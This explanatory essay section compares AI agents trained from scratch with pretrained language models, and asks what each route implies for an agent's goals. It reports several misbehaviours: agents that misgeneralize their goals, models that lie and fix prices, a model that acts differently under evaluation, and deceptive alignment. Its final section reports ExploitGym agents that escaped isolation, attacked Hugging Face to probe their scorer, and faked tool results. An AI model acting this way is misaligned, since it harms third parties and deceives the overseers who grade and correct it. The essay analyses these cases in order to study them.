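Starting from human data has worked better in practice so far. It lets an agent accept goals in words, succeed at some tasks before RL begins, and use knowledge of many situations that no designer had to simulate. The switch by StochasticGoose's developers is a small example, since they had already won a contest without pretraining. But developers have invested far more in large language models than in networks like AdA, so current scores compare a mature method with one that few have tried at scale. A generator that produced millions of games with hidden rules and goals, as Kinetix does for physics puzzles, would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could train a network on these games from random weights, give a pretrained model the same practice, and test both on games that neither the generator nor the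 pretraining text had covered.

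## What each route implies for an agent's goals

RL rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so the reward alone doesn't determine which goal an agent will plan for in unfamiliar settings.

### Does the Sokoban agent have its own objective?

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for weights that earn more reward. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is called the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the reward but not the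 mesa-objective, so the two can differ.

A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do it, because its designer already did. To find out whether a network is a mesa-optimizer, researchers have to look inside it, as they have with the Sokoban agent.

The way the agent builds and prunes routes looks a lot like a search through plans. Taufeeque and colleagues count it as a mesa-optimizer because it follows the route with the strongest activations, which isn't always the one that earns the most reward.

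Route strength may not be an explicitly represented objective. The same activations hold both the plan and its strength, and nobody has found a component that scores a whole plan. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in the visual weights that detect boxes and targets and start routes beside them. On this reading, the network draws routes without using a represented goal, by a procedure that training shaped until it usually put boxes on targets.

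A sharper test would be to find the activations that represent the goal, alter them, and see whether the same machinery then plans for something else, such as pushing boxes into corners. The interventions described earlier changed the agent's routes but not its goal. For now, the agent qualifies if any internal standard for choosing between plans counts as an objective, but probably doesn't if the objective has to be separate from the plans. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

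### A coin at the end of every level

An agent can pursue the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimizer. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents learned by RL from screen pixels. Their only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which lay at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level.

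The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got through the levels well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward.

The training reward gave the agents no reason to prefer the coin, because getting the coin and going right earned the same 10 points in every level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that taught an agent to seek the coin while it continued learning in the altered levels, without any reward information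 from those levels.

Slightly varying a goal's location in training doesn't always stop an agent from relying on location. In a maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

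The CoinRun agent learned two wrong goals, "move right" in its policy and something like "be at the wall" in its value output. The value output was high near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, leaving the place its value output rated highest. A search guided by that value output would aim for the wall, so adding a planner could make the agent better at reaching the wrong place.

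An agent that starts from random weights can take its goals only from its reward and environment. The network has no initial concept of a coin or a game, and no human examples show it what people want. When several goals fit the reward, the network's design and the learning algorithm determine which one the agent learns, and it is not always the one a person would choose. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, which rewarded only opening chests, agents trained where keys were scarce later collected far more keys than they could use. The agents had collected keys more often than they had opened chests, which made collecting keys an easier goal to learn.

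A person who has seen coins in other games would probably guess that the coin in CoinRun matters. A pretrained model could make the same guess from text. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Nobody looked for plans inside these networks.

### The argument that pretraining makes an inner planner likelier

One argument holds that RL is more likely to produce an inner planner if it starts from a pretrained predictor. It has four premises:

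1. Planning requires a model of what follows from an action.
2. Pretraining supplies much of this model.
3. RL rewards the network for using it.
4. Turning such a network into a planner takes only a small change.

Planning by definition requires a model of consequences, but a network doesn't have to acquire that model first. The Sokoban agent learned its small model of pushing boxes during the same training that taught it to plan, so the requirement doesn't favour either route.

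Pretraining supplies more of a world model for some subjects than for others. Othello-GPT learned to track its board, but the general language models that Hwang and colleagues tested couldn't keep track of a chess position. Pretraining is most likely to supply a usable world model for subjects where people have written a lot about what leads to what.

It seems obvious that RL will use an ability that raises the reward. *Appendices*, a supplement to an essay on AI takeover, challenges doubters to show that a pretrained model recognises red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will do something else, such as approach purple ones. It says most people would probably think such a result very hard to get.

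The game experiments come closer to meeting the challenge than one might expect, but neither meets it. After RL, the tic-tac-toe models seemed to rely more on simple facts from the prompt than on the strategic information they already had, but the probes didn't capture any reasoning the models wrote out. The four-in-a-row models mostly ignored the deeper lines of play they wrote out, but that study didn't compare models before and after RL. Both results still suggest that RL rewards whatever works well enough, which may be a shallow use of the model's knowledge.

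The claim that only a small change is needed has mixed support. Venhoff and colleagues recovered much of the gain from RL by steering a base model to use steps it already knew, but only about half of the gain on harder problems. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) uses a partly invented example to illustrate how little RL adds. A network with random weights might produce a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences raises it to 1%, and RL with verifiable rewards raises it to 30%. The total increase is about 49.5 factors of ten, and pretraining accounts for 47 of them, or 95%.

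This measures how improbable the proof was at each stage, not how much of the machinery for planning the network had. The last factor of 300 could include learning to compare alternatives, which would make the network a planner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write in *The Persona Selection Model* that it is very poorly understood how much post-training only draws out existing abilities. They cite evidence on both sides. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in pretraining data, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models seemed to acquire new abilities when fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles.

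The argument gives good reason to think that pretraining shortens the path to an agent that plans in many areas. It gives weaker reason to expect a planner inside the network, since the clearest example, the Sokoban agent, began with random weights. Language models do most of their visible planning in text. Hubinger and colleagues' definition could cover this if text that a model writes for itself counts as part of the system. But a language model can take its objective from the prompt, and will plan for a different goal if the user asks for one. Training has to determine whether the model pursues what the user asked for or only something that usually goes with it.

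### Human characters and alien goals

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give a reason to expect familiar goals from pretrained models. To predict text well, a model has to simulate the people and characters in it, including what they want. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant that users talk to. If this account, called the persona selection model, is right, developers can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would behave that way.

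The theory explains why models trained to slip security flaws into code sometimes go on to express a desire to harm people. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. If the training prompts ask for flawed code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and this effect disappears. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that drives this kind of shift toward malice and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

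AlphaZero was trained from scratch, so it had no simulated people to draw on. Marks and colleagues write that any agency learned this way must be "shoggoth-like", after a fictional alien creature, rather than like a person. They expect RL on a language model to reuse the people it already simulates, because adapting an existing mechanism is easier than building a new one. Reasoning models reuse features from their base models, which fits this expectation.

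Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model prefers and one it dislikes. The model gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88% and the other 1%, even though it was writing as the user and not as the Assistant. Its pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes roughly equal probabilities. A preference that began with the Assistant may therefore affect the rest of the model. They also warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would bias the evidence in the theory's favour.

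Familiar goals can still be bad. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as some people would. The training text also includes fiction about AI. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing its secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover.

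Pretraining also gives a model concepts of tests, graders and deception. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that described it as adding certain annotations to its code only during evaluation. The model then did so when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Hubinger and colleagues worry about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer works towards the training objective only as a means to some other goal. To do this, it needs some understanding of the training process, which a language model's pretraining data may describe in detail but nothing on a CoinRun screen reveals.

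The same concepts could make deception easier to detect. Marks and colleagues expect a model to represent its own deception much as it represents deception by characters in text, so researchers could use that text to train probes. An agent trained from scratch might deceive in ways that match no human concept, and researchers would then have no comparable examples.

### Is imitation safer than reinforcement learning?

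Byrnes argues that imitation makes today's language models fairly safe, and he attributes 99% of their competent behaviour to it. A pretrained model whose training text shows people being kind in a given situation will tend to write kind things in that situation, with no further motive.

Byrnes thinks learning by RL is different. An agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. In the same way, it can learn everything about human kindness without becoming kind. He expects it to manipulate people as it would any other mechanism unless its reward function makes it care about their welfare. He thinks future general AI will learn more like MuZero than like language models, and that nobody yet knows what reward function would make it safe. He also expects language models to lose their advantage as RL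 shapes more of their behaviour.

He is less worried than many about failures like the one in CoinRun, because an agent that keeps learning would miss the coin once, get no reward, and adjust. He makes an exception for actions that can't be undone, such as the agent changing its own reward function, and for experiences the agent deliberately avoids.

In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that agents like MuZero could differ from language models in ways that matter for safety. But he expects training on human feedback, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI to work on both. He also thinks developers would build language models into a MuZero-style agent instead of starting over. PriorZero is a small example of this, although its world model was trained from scratch.

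Marks and colleagues reply differently, with their impression that the persona theory predicted behaviour as well as before even as developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* similarly noticed that Claude Code had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. Byrnes can answer that most of these systems' behaviour still comes from imitation. The main disagreement is therefore about how much RL a model can undergo before this stops being true, which no experiment described here has measured.

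The reweighting formula from the theory section suggests that human habits should survive training if they don't affect the reward. But with DeepSeek's penalty weight of 0.001, if cheating gets a reward 0.01 higher than honest work, the formula multiplies the odds of cheating by about 22,000. Real training may stop well short of the optimum the formula describes, but a small flaw in a checker could still outweigh a strong human tendency towards honesty.

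### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a string called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

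Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed driven mainly by the agents' wish to understand the scorer. The agents did not need to steal the answers, because they had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up their message board. But they held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI had not set up this check. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked.

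The incident shows that language-model agents can plan around a grader and act on those plans at length. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, mostly in small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

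These agents were trying to get a passing score, which is closer to reward hacking than to the behavior of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which missed the reward by pursuing something else. The scorer does resemble the wall in CoinRun in one way, because solving a task and satisfying its scorer normally go together, and an impossible task separates them. But trying to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help peers. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, proposed that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do so.

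The evidence is not enough to choose between these explanations. Wijk and colleagues worked from messages, actions and written reasoning, and they could not run the main model involved. OpenAI reports that written reasoning has become less reliable for monitoring its models. Establishing a mesa-objective, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, would require finding it inside the network. The investigation also didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, so we can't tell from its findings whether the interest in scorers came from human text, RL or both.

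The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. The investigators could then give the same impossible tasks to copies of a model saved at different points in training, and see when it began to look for ways around the scorer.
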